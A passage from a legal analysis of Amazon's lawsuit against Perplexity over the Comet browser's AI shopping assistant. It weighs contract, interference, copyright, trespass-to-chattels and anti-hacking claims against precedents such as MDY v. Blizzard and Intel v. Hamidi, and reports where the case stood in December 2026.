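Amazon could similarly argue that Perplexity accepted the Conditions of Use if Perplexity employees tested the Assistant in Amazon accounts. They probably did, since Perplexity promotes its browser for shopping. But a breach by a few testers would justify a smaller remedy than a ban on the product, because most purchases come from customers who have their own contracts with Amazon.

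Amazon would have a stronger claim over the "Buy with Pro" accounts of 2024, because Perplexity held them itself and was clearly a customer. Perplexity ended the practice, however, so a claim could bring damages for the past but would hardly justify an injunction against Comet.

Amazon might also sue over Perplexity's alleged promise in November 2024 to keep AI agents out of the store. Such a claim would avoid the question of who accepted the Conditions of Use, because it would rest on Perplexity's own agreement. Amazon would have to prove that the promise covered more than Perplexity's own purchasing. California law would normally also require Amazon to show that it gave Perplexity something in return.

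### Suing Perplexity for its customers' breach

Amazon could instead accuse Perplexity of inducing customers to break their contracts with Amazon. In California, the plaintiff has to prove that a valid contract existed, that the defendant knew about it and intentionally acted to bring about a breach, and that the breach caused damage. The defendant doesn't have to be a party to the contract.

This theory fits the dispute better than a direct contract claim. Kaba had told Perplexity in October 2025 that Comet's agent violated the Conditions of Use, so Perplexity could not easily deny knowing about them. The August ruling may even help Amazon. If shoppers access Amazon with the Assistant's help, they are the ones who break the terms they accepted by using an unidentified agent. Perplexity supplies that agent and encourages them to use it.

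The Ninth Circuit considered a similar claim in *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010). MDY sold a program that played the online game *World of Warcraft* automatically, which the game's terms forbade. The court held that players who used it broke a contract but did not infringe copyright by doing so. Blizzard also claimed that MDY had wrongfully interfered with its contracts, and the court sent that claim back to the lower court because the facts were still in dispute.

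Intent and damage would be the hardest parts for Amazon to prove. Perplexity made a general tool for any website, and it can argue that it wanted customers to shop, not to break a contract that few of them had read. The purpose of the August 2025 Comet update would again be important evidence. To prove damage, Amazon could point to its engineers' time, but it would have to show that this cost came from customers' breaches and not from its own decision to keep agents out.

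*MDY* also weakened another theory that had worked for Ticketmaster. In 2007 the judge accepted that RMG probably infringed copyright, because its computers made temporary copies of Ticketmaster's pages while RMG was violating the terms for viewing them. After *MDY*, Amazon would need to show that the broken term was connected to one of the copyright owner's exclusive rights, such as copying. A rule that agents must identify themselves seems to have little connection to those rights.

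Ticketmaster had also relied on a federal ban on bypassing technical protections for copyrighted works, because RMG's software got past the puzzles that test whether a visitor is human. Amazon's barrier against the Assistant might resemble those puzzles, but it protected private accounts, and a customer's order history or saved payment card is mostly not creative work that copyright covers.

The judge in RMG declined to rely on the CFAA in granting Ticketmaster's injunction because Ticketmaster had not quantified its loss to meet the law's $5,000 requirement. Amazon has done better at quantifying its loss, but RMG shows that a website can get an injunction against a toolmaker without the CFAA, the law Amazon originally chose.

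### Trespass to chattels

Amazon's lawyers had compared Perplexity to a trespasser from the start. Ordinary trespass law covers land. Trespass to chattels, the equivalent for movable property, including servers, means intentionally interfering with something that belongs to someone else. Retail Insight Network noted that the August ruling left such claims open.

The main obstacle in California is *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003). A former Intel employee sent six rounds of critical emails to thousands of the company's staff and kept going after Intel told him to stop. California's Supreme Court ruled for him 4–3 because the emails did not damage Intel's computers or impair how they worked. Staff lost time reading and trying to block the messages, but the court held that this was not an injury to the computers.

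That decision is bad for Amazon because its clearest evidence of harm is the time its engineers spent detecting and blocking the Assistant. Those hours may count as loss under the CFAA, but under *Hamidi* they don't establish a trespass.

Amazon would have to show that the Assistant's requests slow its servers, take up meaningful capacity or threaten to do either. It might try the reasoning in an earlier federal case, *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000). Bidder's Edge, which ran a site that compared online auctions, sent eBay's servers roughly 100,000 requests a day. The judge granted an injunction even though this was only a small share of eBay's traffic, partly because other companies might do the same and together overload the system.

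The comparison with Comet is weak for now. A crawler may open thousands of pages that no customer wanted to see, but the Assistant opens pages to complete a purchase that the shopper might otherwise have made by hand, and it may open fewer than the shopper would. A claim based on future overload would be more plausible if agents began to check prices around the clock for millions of people. Even then, Amazon would have to address whether the shopper or Perplexity is interfering with its servers.

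### Claims against shoppers

A contract claim against a customer who uses an agent avoids the problem of consent, because the customer has accepted the Conditions of Use. The notice Amazon showed to Muse users would strengthen the claim, since someone who continues after reading it can't say the rule was buried in the terms.

The claim would still be worth almost nothing. An order placed by an agent is a sale, and Amazon would struggle to prove that one customer's battery order had cost it more than a few cents in engineering time. Suing many customers would be expensive and unpopular.

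The notice also does little to support an anti-hacking claim, because it told customers that the agent was unauthorized but not that they had lost permission to use their own accounts.

### Where the lawsuit stands

The latest reported step in the lawsuit is the amended complaint of 21 September. As of early December 2026, no new injunction motion or settlement had been reported. There is no injunction against Perplexity, so customers can use the Assistant on Amazon as far as Amazon's technical measures allow.

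Amazon can still ask the Supreme Court to review the August ruling. The deadline is 9 December 2026, 90 days after the Ninth Circuit refused the rehearing, and a justice can extend it by up to 60 days. The Supreme Court takes few cases and is especially reluctant to review rulings made before a trial. It also tends to wait until appeals courts disagree, and the Ninth Circuit was the first to apply the CFAA to an AI agent. Amazon's new allegation is another reason for the justices to wait, because the August ruling was based on facts that Amazon now says are wrong.

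Congress could settle the matter more directly. In 2016 it passed the Better Online Ticket Sales Act, which bans software that gets around the security measures and purchase limits on ticket-selling websites. That law doesn't depend on what "access" meant when Congress passed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in 1986. No equivalent federal statute covers AI shopping agents.
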